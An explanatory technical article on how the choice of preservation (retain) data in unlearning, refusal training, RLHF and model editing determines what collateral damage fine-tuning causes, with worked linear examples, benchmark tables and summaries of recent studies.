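# How the choice of preservation data shapes what safety fine-tuning damages

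## What is preservation data, and where does safety training use it?

Preservation data is data on which training penalises a language model for changing its behaviour. Developers need it when they want to change one thing about a finished model, such as its knowledge of weapons or its willingness to help with a crime, without affecting its other abilities. There are too many of these abilities to list or train on, so developers choose a sample of text or questions to represent them. The model's behaviour can still change in unintended ways outside that sample.

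Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used preservation data in unlearning, which is further training that makes a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour. They removed knowledge of biological and cyber attacks from several open models. For biology, they drew the forget set, the examples whose knowledge the model should lose, from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Their preservation data was Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless biology papers to use as preservation data but left them out. Their method worked better when the preservation data had little in common with the forget set, because related text risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again.

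The training therefore changed the model's behavior on the PubMed papers and preserved it on encyclopedia prose. Nothing in the training measured the effect on, for instance, the virology that a first-year student learns. The scores below are for Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They are percentages of correct answers to four-choice questions, so guessing would score about 25. WMDP-Bio is the team's own test of hazardous biology, and MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects.

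| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

The general score hardly moved, because virology is one of 57 subjects and a fall of 26.5 points there lowers an equally weighted average by less than half a point. Li and colleagues noticed the loss because they had scored a few neighbouring subjects separately. They counted it as a fault of the method, since the virology in MMLU is introductory. Virology also fell on two larger models, from 57.2 to 22.3 on Yi-34B and from 50.0 to 34.3 on Mixtral-8x7B. No one knows what else these models lost outside the subjects tested.

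### Loss, reference model and KL divergence

Unlearning is one use of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from what the trainer wants. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. A correct token given probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one given probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

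Holding a model steady takes a record of how it behaved before. The reference model, a frozen copy from before the intervention, supplies that record. Given the same prompt, the reference model and the model in training each produce a probability distribution over possible outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

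KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With the reference model as P, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. With the fine-tuned model as P, it is 0.311.

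The order of the two models matters, and the literature uses both orders. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts the original model first, which penalizes the current model most for dropping answers that the original gave high probability. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) puts the current model first, which most heavily penalizes new behaviors that the original model gave low probability.

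### One objective, three regions

Most training methods that use preservation data minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_change(target data) + λ · L_preserve(preservation data)

The first term falls as the intended change takes hold, for example as the model gives less probability to the hazardous text. The second grows as the model departs from its old behaviour on the preservation data. The number λ sets the trade-off between the two. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes most unlearning objectives in this form, and *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common choice for λ is 1. Li and colleagues settled on 1,200 for Zephyr-7B and 350 for Yi-34B. Values of λ are hard to compare across methods because each method's terms have their own scale.

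The sum divides all possible inputs into three regions: those where the model's behavior should change, those where it should stay the same, and everything else. The third region is by far the largest, but neither term measures the model's behavior there. Training can still change that behavior, because the same parameters produce the answers in all three regions.

Ji and colleagues trained a model to forget a document about Isaac Newton by raising its loss on that document, with a KL penalty on retain documents that covered Aristotle. They then asked the model where Newton, Aristotle and Geoffrey Hinton, who appeared in neither set, were born. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the model still answered all three questions. After five, it said it didn't know about Newton, as intended, and still answered that Aristotle was born in Stagira in 384 BCE, but it had also stopped answering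 about Hinton. By the tenth epoch, all three answers had become repetitions of the word "Christmas", which comes from Newton's date of birth. Three questions are only an illustration, but they show that a model can lose knowledge outside both sets before it loses what the retain set covers. Checking only Newton and Aristotle at epoch five would have missed the loss of the Hinton answer.

The third region includes familiar questions in unfamiliar contexts as well as missing topics. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a model after unlearning with the method of Li and colleagues. It scored 56.4 on plain MMLU, but only 29.4 when each MMLU question was preceded by a question from the hazardous WMDP set. Some of that drop may come from the distracting prefix, which could lower any model's score. But a model unlearned with Ling and colleagues' own method dropped less, from 56.6 to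 43.0, so much of the damage comes from the choice of method. In one example, the first model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface about biosecurity review.

### What plays the preserving role

In unlearning, the preservation data is called the retain set. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly, defining the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set, and the ideal result as a model trained on that data alone. For a large language model, this is too much text to train on again, so in practice methods use a small subset, as Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) point out in *CURaTE*. The TOFU benchmark, which concerns 200 invented authors, provides a retain set containing data about the authors the model should still remember. Maini and colleagues expected that finding a suitable retain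 set for a real deletion request would itself be a challenge.

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and they mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because training on refusals alone would teach it to refuse too much. The harmless requests are the preservation data, although developers seldom call them that. The answers paired with them may be the model's own from before the training, or good answers from another source. The typical collateral damage, or unintended loss, is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers have studied how to choose these harmless requests much less than how to choose retain sets.

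In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model, trained on people's preferences between answers, scores the responses of the model in training. Pure pursuit of the score would lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors, so trainers subtract a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

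Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response generated by the current model π, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β corresponds to λ. The formula fits the common objective but, unusually, uses the same prompts as both target data and preservation data. The penalty therefore pulls the model back toward π_ref only on the prompts where the reward pushes it away.

Some trainers therefore add a separate preservation loss on ordinary text. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says this requires far more pretraining text than reinforcement learning data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used the supervised fine-tuning set instead because the original pretraining data was unavailable.

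Model editing changes one fact, or a batch of facts, by computing an update to a few of the model's weight matrices. The requirement that other facts stay unchanged is called locality. ROME, an influential early method, treats a weight matrix as a store that maps keys (internal vectors that represent a subject) to values (the information the model stores about that subject). It looks for the update that inserts the new value while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible, and it estimates what those other keys look like from a sample of Wikipedia text. This sample is preservation data that someone has to choose, even though ROME uses it only once, to compute a table of statistics, and does not train on it.

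### Unlearning algorithms and retain losses

The unlearning methods differ mainly in L_change. Gradient ascent, the oldest and simplest of the common methods, raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. That loss has no upper limit, so training keeps changing the model after the knowledge is gone. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent on its own soon made a model produce gibberish. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with the ordinary training loss on a retain set.

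Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the remedy of Zhang and colleagues, compares the model with the reference model on each forget answer and pushes down the answer's probability less strongly once it is much lower than it was. In a simple setting, the loss for an answer is 2 · ln(1 + p/p_ref), where p is the probability the model gives it and p_ref is the probability the reference model gives it. At the start, when p equals p_ref, NPO pushes as strongly as gradient ascent. When p has fallen to a tenth of p_ref, it pushes about 18 per cent as strongly.

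Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, targets a model's activations (the numbers each layer computes for each token) rather than its output probabilities. On forget text, it pushes one layer's activations towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, which later layers cannot use. On retain text, it penalises the squared distance between the current activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model.

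Outside RMU, the preserving term usually takes one of two forms, as *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) sets out:

- The ordinary training loss on the retain set keeps the correct answers there probable. It does not care how the model ranks the wrong ones, and it welcomes an improvement over the original.
- The KL retain loss compares the full distribution over next tokens with that of the reference model. It therefore penalises any departure, including a change for the better, and it needs the reference model's outputs during training.

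KL gives more information about each token, but neither loss gives any about text outside the retain set. Trainers also don't always use the whole retain set. Maini and colleagues limited the retain examples in each epoch to the number of forget examples, to keep the compute used for unlearning proportional to the size of the forget set. Their smallest forget set holds 40 questions about two authors, so over five epochs a method can use at most 200 of the 3,960 retain examples.

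### Why the damage can be silent

Damage in the third region is silent when it can happen without changing any number the trainer monitors. L_preserve is averaged only over the preservation data. If the yes-or-no question from the earlier example is outside that data, its shift from 0.9 to 0.6 adds nothing to the loss, so the loss does not push the answer back toward 0.9.

An evaluation after training could still catch the shift, but evaluations often use the same data or data much like it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework that brings the main unlearning benchmarks together, describes the retain set as "used to aid and assess performance preservation". TOFU's utility score, for example, combines nine numbers, three of which come from the retain set itself. The other six come from questions about real authors and world facts, which test knowledge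 outside the retain set but cover a narrow range. *PreUnlearn* (2026) warns more generally that standard benchmarks can miss collateral damage.

A model can get worse even on the data meant to preserve its abilities. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget 5 per cent of the invented authors in the benchmark, its answers about the retained authors got sharply worse, although the training was supposed to protect that knowledge. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and those about world facts hardly changed.

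## Why can a model keep its preserved data intact and still lose other abilities?

Many different weight changes leave a model's outputs on the preservation data unchanged but affect its outputs on other inputs differently. Training finds one of these changes, which may damage an ability that the preservation data doesn't cover while the preserving loss stays low. A model with three weights is enough to show the problem, with arithmetic simple enough to check by hand.

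### A model with three weights

The model takes three numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get w·x, its score for the correct answer to a question. The three numbers indicate, in order, whether the question involves viruses, laboratory methods and school teaching (1 for yes, 0 for no). The forget example is a question about handling viruses in a laboratory, (1, 1, 0), and unlearning must lower its score by 1. Two harmless questions are used only for testing: a school question about viruses, (1, 0, 1), and a school question about laboratory methods, (0, 1, 1).

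A weight change Δ changes the score of a question x by Δ·x, so unlearning requires Δ₁ + Δ₂ = −1. Infinitely many changes satisfy this. The example uses the smallest, measured by the sum of squares, because gradient descent on a linear model with more weights than examples ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) relies on this known result. The result holds because each step moves the weights only along the training inputs, so the total change is a combination of those inputs.

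With no preservation data, the smallest change splits the drop evenly between two weights, and each school question loses ½. Suppose we preserve (1, 0, 0), a plain question about viruses. Its score must stay fixed, so Δ₁ is 0 and Δ₂ must be −1. The school virus question then loses nothing, but the school laboratory question loses 1, twice as much as with no preservation data. Preserving (0, 1, 0), a plain laboratory question, swaps these losses. Preserving both plain questions makes forgetting impossible, because Δ₁ and Δ₂ would both have to be 0 and still add up to −1.

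| Preserved | Weight change | Preserving loss | School virus question | School laboratory question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−½, −½, 0) | none | −½ | −½ |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| both | no solution | | | |

In both runs with a single preserved question, the preserving loss is zero and the forget example drops by exactly 1. A trainer who watched only those two numbers could not tell the runs apart, although they damaged different abilities. The losses on the two school questions also add up to 1 in every run, so the preservation data moved the damage without reducing it.

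Real training uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint, so a case that would be impossible under the constraint ends in a compromise. If both terms of the objective are squared errors and λ is 1, then with both plain questions preserved, the forget example falls by only ⅔ and each preserved question loses ⅓. Li and colleagues faced a similar conflict when they left harmless biology papers out of their preservation data.

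The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let r be what remains of the forget input f after subtracting the part that some combination of the preserved inputs can reproduce. Null-space projection, used in model editing, does this subtraction on a large scale. The smallest weight change is −r/(r·r), and it changes the score of a question q by −(q·r)/(r·r). A thousand preserved inputs that are all multiples of (1, 0, 0) therefore protect no more than one of them does. When some combination of the preserved inputs nearly reproduces f, r is short and the weight change has to be large.

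In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another, and "replay" mixes old examples into the new training. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found that replay, too, can prevent one error while causing another. They constructed a case with two old examples, x₁ and x₂, and a new one, x₃, where only x₂ overlaps with both of the others. Training on x₃ alone disturbs x₂ and leaves x₁ correct. Replaying x₂ keeps x₂ correct but introduces an error on x₁. If x₁ occurs in nearly every earlier task, replay does more harm than good. They proved that replaying a single example can make forgetting persist when it would otherwise vanish as tasks accumulate.

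For some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen old examples provably increases forgetting on average. This also happened in a small image network that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. Replaying a few old images increased forgetting, and replay began to help only at four or more. When the network learned 0s against 1s and then 6s against 7s, replay helped from the start. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified data model, that forgetting can persist even when all the old data is replayed, if noise from later tasks outweighs the signal of an earlier one.

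### Retraining as the standard of comparison

In the three-weight model, any change to a school question is damage, but a real deletion can be expected to weaken some abilities. A model that had never seen half of its couch pictures would recognise couches less well, so an unlearning method that produces the same drop has worked correctly. A comparison with the original model would count that drop as damage. Researchers therefore often compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the goal as keeping the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a test set within a small tolerance ε.

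Retraining takes so much compute that this standard is mostly limited to small experiments. A deeper problem is that the effect of unlearning can depend on the order in which a model was trained on its data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets in four different orders, and then unlearned the same dataset from each. They measured the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and found that it differed by more than 20 points between some orders. For linear regression, they proved that if two models are trained on the same data in different orders, gradient ascent drives them apart exponentially fast, so they cannot both match a single retrained model. Their argument covers only methods that use the forget set alone, and a retain set might supply the missing information.

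The retrained model is also an imperfect example of a model that doesn't know the forget set. On TOFU, according to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model trained without the forget set still correctly answers a considerable share of the questions about it, probably because the invented authors resemble one another. Still, retraining gives the clearest definition of unnecessary damage, and the main theory of where that damage occurs depends on it.

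### Damage that grows with overlap

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, asked on which individual examples an unlearned model differs from a retrained one. They began with linear regression, under these assumptions: the true outputs follow a linear rule plus random noise of variance σ², the inputs come from a normal distribution, there are more examples than weights, and unlearning consists of T steps of gradient ascent on one deleted example x_f. For a retained example x_q, the expected squared error then exceeds that of the retrained model by

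(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η|x_f|²)^T − 1) / |x_f|²]²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the training set grows. Here η is the step size, and x_q · x_f is the overlap between the two examples.

The formula follows because each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η|x_f|² and shifts the prediction for x_q in proportion to the overlap. The excess loss is proportional to the square of that shift, so an example with twice the overlap has four times the excess loss. The damage also accelerates, so with |x_f| = 1 and η = 0.05, c is about 2.5 after 10 steps and about 33 after 20.

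That result involves no preservation data. To study the effect of such data, Dolgova and Stich analysed random labelling, which trains the model on the forget examples with labels chosen by coin flip, combined with fine-tuning on the retained examples with their correct labels. Their model was logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. They assumed that the inputs are linearly independent, so the model can fit every training example, and that training runs to convergence with a penalty on large weights that shrinks to zero.

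Under their Proposition 3.3, a model fine-tuned with the full retain set matches the retrained model on every retained training example, but it may not match on a new query. If the query combines retained and forget inputs, the unlearned model loses the score that the retrained model assigns to the forget part.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the retained example is (1, 0), with a score of 2, and the forget example is (1, 1). Retraining on the retained example alone gives the smallest weights that fit it, (2, 0). These weights also give the forget example a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88. Fine-tuning with random labels pulls the forget example's score towards 0, a probability of 0.50, while keeping the retained example's score at 2. Only the weights (2, −2) produce both scores. With these weights, a new query halfway between the two examples, (1, ½), scores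 1 instead of 2, and its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to target mismatch, meaning that the coin flips contradict what the remaining data imply about the deleted example. If the retrained model had also given the forget example a score of 0, performance on the new query would not have suffered. A better target for the forget examples can repair the mismatch, but more fine-tuning on the retain set can't, because the model already fits that set perfectly.

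### Half of the couches

Dolgova and Stich tested the idea on image classifiers. With handwritten digits, deleting the 9s did more damage, compared with retraining, to digits whose internal representations were closer to those of 9. Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ResNet-56, a standard image network. They deleted half the training images of couches and averaged the results over five runs. The scores are percentages of images classified correctly.

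| Method | All test images | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1 | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labelling | 67.9 | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8 | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images. Across the whole test set, it scores within a point of a model retrained without those images, but it scores 25 points lower on the couches it was supposed to keep. As with virology in MMLU, the loss was not visible in the average. The gap widened when Dolgova and Stich deleted 90 per cent of the couches. Influence unlearning then differed from retraining by an average of only 2.9 points across four standard measures, but it recognised 17.6 per cent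 of the remaining training couches, compared with 98.8 per cent for the retrained model.

Local Teacher Distillation is their remedy. It replaces the coin flips with an estimate of what a retrained model would predict:

1. Find the 1,000 retained images whose representations are most similar to the average deleted image.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, on those images with their correct labels.
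3. Record the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the deleted images.
4. Train the original model to match those probabilities on the deleted images and the correct labels on the retain set.

With half of the couches deleted, the method's average gap from retraining on the four standard measures was 2.4 points, against 6.6 for the next best method. It took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining. But random labelling came closer to the retrained model on test couches, and at 90 per cent deletion, the method recognised only 75.6 per cent of the remaining training couches.

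One of their checks closely resembles the three-weight example. They trained the teacher on random retained images, or on the most distant ones, instead of the nearest. All three final models scored 99.4 per cent on the retain set, so retain accuracy could not show which was closest to the retrained model. On the deleted couches, the retrained model scored 47.4 per cent, compared with 53.4 for the version using the nearest images, 20.0 for random ones and 15.9 for distant ones.

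The experiments used fairly uniform forget sets, and the method trains on the whole retain set. Both conditions are hard to meet for a language model. Dolgova and Stich suggest using a separate teacher for each cluster of deleted examples when the forget set is more varied.

### How a small set can protect a great deal

Shared weights can spread protection between abilities as well as damage. In the three-weight model, suppose the trainer preserves the school virus question, (1, 0, 1), instead of a plain question. The smallest change is then (−⅓, −⅔, ⅓). The school laboratory question loses ⅓, compared with ½ when there is no preservation data, because the two school questions share the third weight. If the trainer preserves both school questions, the change (−½, −½, ½) achieves complete forgetting with no loss on either. The plain questions about viruses and laboratory methods then lose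 ½ each. Complete forgetting makes their combined loss of 1 unavoidable, because their inputs add up to the forget example.

In language models, this kind of sharing can be very effective. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. When 1 per cent of the training mix was pretraining text, the loss on other pretraining text almost stopped rising. For their largest model, that 1 per cent is at most about 14 million tokens over a full run, against 100 billion in pretraining. In their fitted formula, adding pretraining text has the same effect as enlarging the model. The rise in loss contains a term proportional to 1/((1 + B·p)·N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, p is the share of pretraining text, and B and α depend on the domain.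 With their constants, 1 per cent of pretraining text divides that term by about 2 when the model is fine-tuned on Wikipedia and by about 28 when it is fine-tuned on a set of mathematics problems.

The preservation text doesn't have to come from the model's original pretraining data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted a Llama model with only the start-of-document marker, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while applying a KL penalty on the generated text. Forgetting on three general benchmarks almost disappeared. The KL penalty worked equally well on text from another developer's corpus. Using the ordinary training loss on that text instead caused more forgetting than no protection, possibly because the model also had to learn the new text.

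Marek and colleagues also found that a model with 6 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, could not learn more Spanish without losing English at any penalty strength. The same architecture could do so when it had been trained on far less text. A model needs spare capacity to learn something new while preserving everything else, much as the three-weight model needs a free direction in which to change.

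Unlearning experiments also show that protection can extend beyond the retained examples. When Ling and colleagues cut their preservation data from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, repeated more often, the MMLU score fell only from 56.6 to 56.0. With no preserving term, it was 26.8, close to the score expected from random guessing. *GUARD* (2025), an unlearning method that estimates the influence of individual training examples, lost somewhat more when it used a fifth of the retain set. One measure of damage to retained answers rose from 14.3 to 17.8, and another, based on probabilities, rose from 2.9 to 5.7.

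These results are good evidence that a small, broad sample can preserve general ability, but weaker evidence about abilities close to the target. Training on Verilog need not contradict anything a model has already learned, whereas unlearning requires the model to fail on some questions and succeed on others that share most of their features. Average loss and general benchmarks can also miss narrow damage. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adds old data to training when the model's loss on that kind of data rises. The method reduced forgetting on tests of four capabilities even when the old data was only a substitute for the original data, but it can respond only to forgetting that raises the loss on the old data available to it.

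### What carries over to language models

In any network, linear or not, two settings of the weights have the same preserving loss if they produce the same outputs on the preservation data. Large language models have billions of weights, so many different settings can produce the same outputs on a few thousand preserved passages.

The linear model's geometry applies approximately to neural networks when weight changes are small. A small change Δ to a network's weights alters an output by about Δ·g(x), where g(x) is the gradient, a list of how sensitive that output is to each weight. Gradients then play the role that inputs play in the linear model, and a KL penalty close to the reference model grows roughly with the square of the change. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) notes that linear results apply to deep networks in the neural tangent kernel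 regime, where training barely alters those gradients. Unlearning often involves much larger changes, and certainly does when gradient ascent reduces a model's output to gibberish. Language models are also usually trained with optimisers that do not minimise the size of the weight change. The squared-overlap formula and Proposition 3.3 are therefore analogies for language models, and we should not expect their exact quantities to hold.

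Ling and colleagues' experiments give direct evidence of this pattern. Their method moves a model's activations on hazardous text towards those that ordinary text produces. They compared it with a version that pushes the activations away instead. Both versions penalise changes in how the model processes Wikipedia text. The two scored almost the same on hazardous biology (29.3 and 29.5) and on plain MMLU (56.6 and 57.1). But when a hazardous question was placed before each MMLU question, the version that pushes activations away scored 24.0, about the level of guessing, while their own method scored 43.0. The original model scores 55.9 on that test, only about two points below its plain MMLU score, so distraction from the added question explains little of either drop. When the penalty in their own method was weakened to about a third of its strength, its score fell by 1.3 points on plain MMLU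 and by 13.7 on the prefaced questions.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made a Llama model forget four topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They graded the retain questions by distance from each topic and kept the most distant subjects out of training. After unlearning with gradient difference, the score on those unseen subjects fell from 57.2 to 47.0. On the closest subjects, such as other facts about the shuttle, it fell from 44.0 to 17.3, even though the retain set included questions on them. Their own method reduced the scores far less, to 54.6 and 38.7, but its largest loss was also on the subjects closest to the forgotten topics.

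Closeness is harder to define for a language model than for a vector with three numbers. Peleg and colleagues asked models which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". Unless the retain set included harmless uses of the word, every method but theirs produced a wrong answer or gibberish. Capitalised "Challenger" always triggered RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, but lower-case "challenger" did not.

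## Where does the damage from unlearning fall, and can it be predicted?

Topic is the most common measure of how close a text is to the forget set. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le sorted Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103 into ten topics by clustering their embeddings, vectors that lie close together when passages have similar meanings. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, and they unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their unlearning algorithms were gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its own earlier output with the scores of the unwanted tokens lowered. They then tested every unlearned model on passages from all ten topics.

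They mainly measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. For Llama with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

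| Text | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before (%) | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0 | 2.9 |

The damage shrank with distance from the forgotten topic but still reached unrelated subjects. On average, this pattern held for both models and all three algorithms. Gradient ascent achieved only partial forgetting, with the model still answering 52.1 per cent of the questions about the forget set correctly, yet it lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 2.9 points. Perplexity on those subjects more than doubled, which makes the damage look worse than the drop in accuracy does.

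Gradient ascent did by far the most damage. On Qwen it multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied it by 1.05 to 1.65 across both models. Su and colleagues link this gap to the missing retain term in gradient ascent. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the three algorithms also train on the forget set in different ways, and NPO and UNDIAL had very little effect on it. The large perplexity ratios come from unlearning without preservation data, and a developer who uses a retain set should expect smaller ones.

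*RippleBench* (2025) reports a similar decline in damage with distance when hazardous biology is unlearned from a Llama 3 model. With nearly every method, accuracy fell sharply on topics near the target and recovered on more distant ones, although the pattern varied by method. Accuracy also fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on differently worded questions about the same topics, so the methods had partly suppressed answers to particular questions instead of removing the underlying knowledge.

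### Predicting the damage before training

The damage varied with the choice of forget set even when the model, algorithm and settings stayed the same. Some topics did more harm elsewhere when they were unlearned, and some were more easily harmed. Su and colleagues therefore tried to predict the damage from the text alone. For a forget set f and a set of test passages e, they predicted the ratio

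ρ = ln(perplexity of e after / before) / ln(perplexity of f after / before)

Since the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, ρ is the rise in loss on the test passages divided by the rise on the forget set. A ρ of 0 means no collateral damage, and a ρ of 1 means that loss rose as much on the test passages as on the forget set. The average ratios in the table above correspond to a ρ of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. Dividing by the rise on the forget set prevents an algorithm from looking safe just because it forgot little.

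The predictor used 80 features of each pair of sets. Some were properties of one set, such as the length of its passages, the variety of its vocabulary and the spread of its embeddings. Others were comparisons of the two, such as the distance between the centres of their embeddings. The predictor did not use the unlearned model or any gradients. Su and colleagues fitted three standard regression models, one linear (ridge regression) and two that combine many decision trees.

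They set one topic aside for a final test. Among the other nine, they repeatedly trained regressions on eight topics and predicted the damage from forget sets in the ninth. The table gives R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. Each row uses the regression that did best on the nine topics, since a developer would have to choose one before seeing the final test.

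| Model and algorithm | R² across nine topics | R² on the tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Prediction carried over well for UNDIAL but only moderately for the other two, and a single unseen topic is a weak test. For Qwen with gradient ascent, ridge regression reached 0.75 on the tenth topic, while the method that had seemed better reached 0.50, so the choice of regression mattered a good deal.

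The distance between the centres of the forget set and the test passages was the strongest single predictor of damage, which was greater when the two were closer. Forget sets with longer passages, or passages that closely resembled one another, also tended to do more damage. Features of the test passages alone mattered less. This fits the projection theory from the previous section, in which damage depends on how a question overlaps with the forget set.

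Su and colleagues suggest using the predictor to rank forget sets by risk, so that developers can reject the worst or add retain data where damage is likely. This requires only that the predictor put the sets in the right order, but the evidence that it does is inconsistent. They report a rank correlation of 0.93 between predicted and observed damage for gradient ascent, but 0.54 for gradient ascent on Llama in a control experiment that they say used the same procedure. A correlation of 0.93 would make the ranking dependable, but 0.54 would leave many pairs of forget sets in the wrong order. In the same control, distance between centres alone reached a correlation of 0.43.

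Training the predictor first requires completed unlearning runs on one model with one algorithm, and 100 such runs produced about 1.5 terabytes of saved models. The predictor therefore saves work only for someone who expects many more unlearning requests on the same model. Because it predicts average perplexity over a set of passages, it could also miss the loss of a few facts within them.

### Requests for facts the model never learned

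A person who asks a developer to delete their personal information can't see which details the model has memorised, so their request may omit some of these and include others that the model had not memorised. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested both mistakes on TOFU's invented authors in *Confess What You Know* (2026). They trained a Llama-2-7B model on the authors but held back some facts about 20 of them. For each of the 20, they chose five facts from the training data to include in the request, five others from the training data to omit, and five facts that they had held back.

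They then ran gradient ascent twice, once on the 100 requested facts that the model knew, and once on those facts plus the 100 it had never seen. The table shows the probability of the correct answers after 60 training steps.

| Facts tested | Before | Request with known facts only | Request with never-seen facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known, omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
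| Other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding facts that the model didn't know doubled the length of the unlearning request. This barely improved forgetting and did much more harm to the other authors. Differences in forgetting don't explain the extra harm. After 48 steps, the longer request had lowered scores to 0.350 on the requested known answers and 0.435 on the other authors. The shorter request eventually lowered the known answers further, to 0.312, but left the other authors at 0.658. Part of the harm could still come from the longer request's size. A control that added 100 more known facts would have settled this.

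Kim and colleagues explain the harm through gradients. For a small step of size η, the rise in loss on the retained facts is approximately

η · (½ · g_known · g_retain + ½ · g_unseen · g_retain)

where each g is the average gradient of the loss on one group of facts, and the halves reflect the equal numbers of known and never-seen facts. Throughout training, the second overlap was much larger than the first. A known fact about one author has a gradient that is largely specific to that author. The model has no such memory of an unseen fact, and its guess probably rests on general patterns in how it answers questions about authors. Lowering the probability of that guess weakens the same patterns for everyone else.

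Gradient ascent also pushes harder on answers that the model doesn't know. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The slope is 0.005 for a memorised token with probability 0.995, and 0.9, or 180 times as large, for an unfamiliar token with probability 0.1. Facts that the model doesn't know can therefore dominate the update at the start of training.

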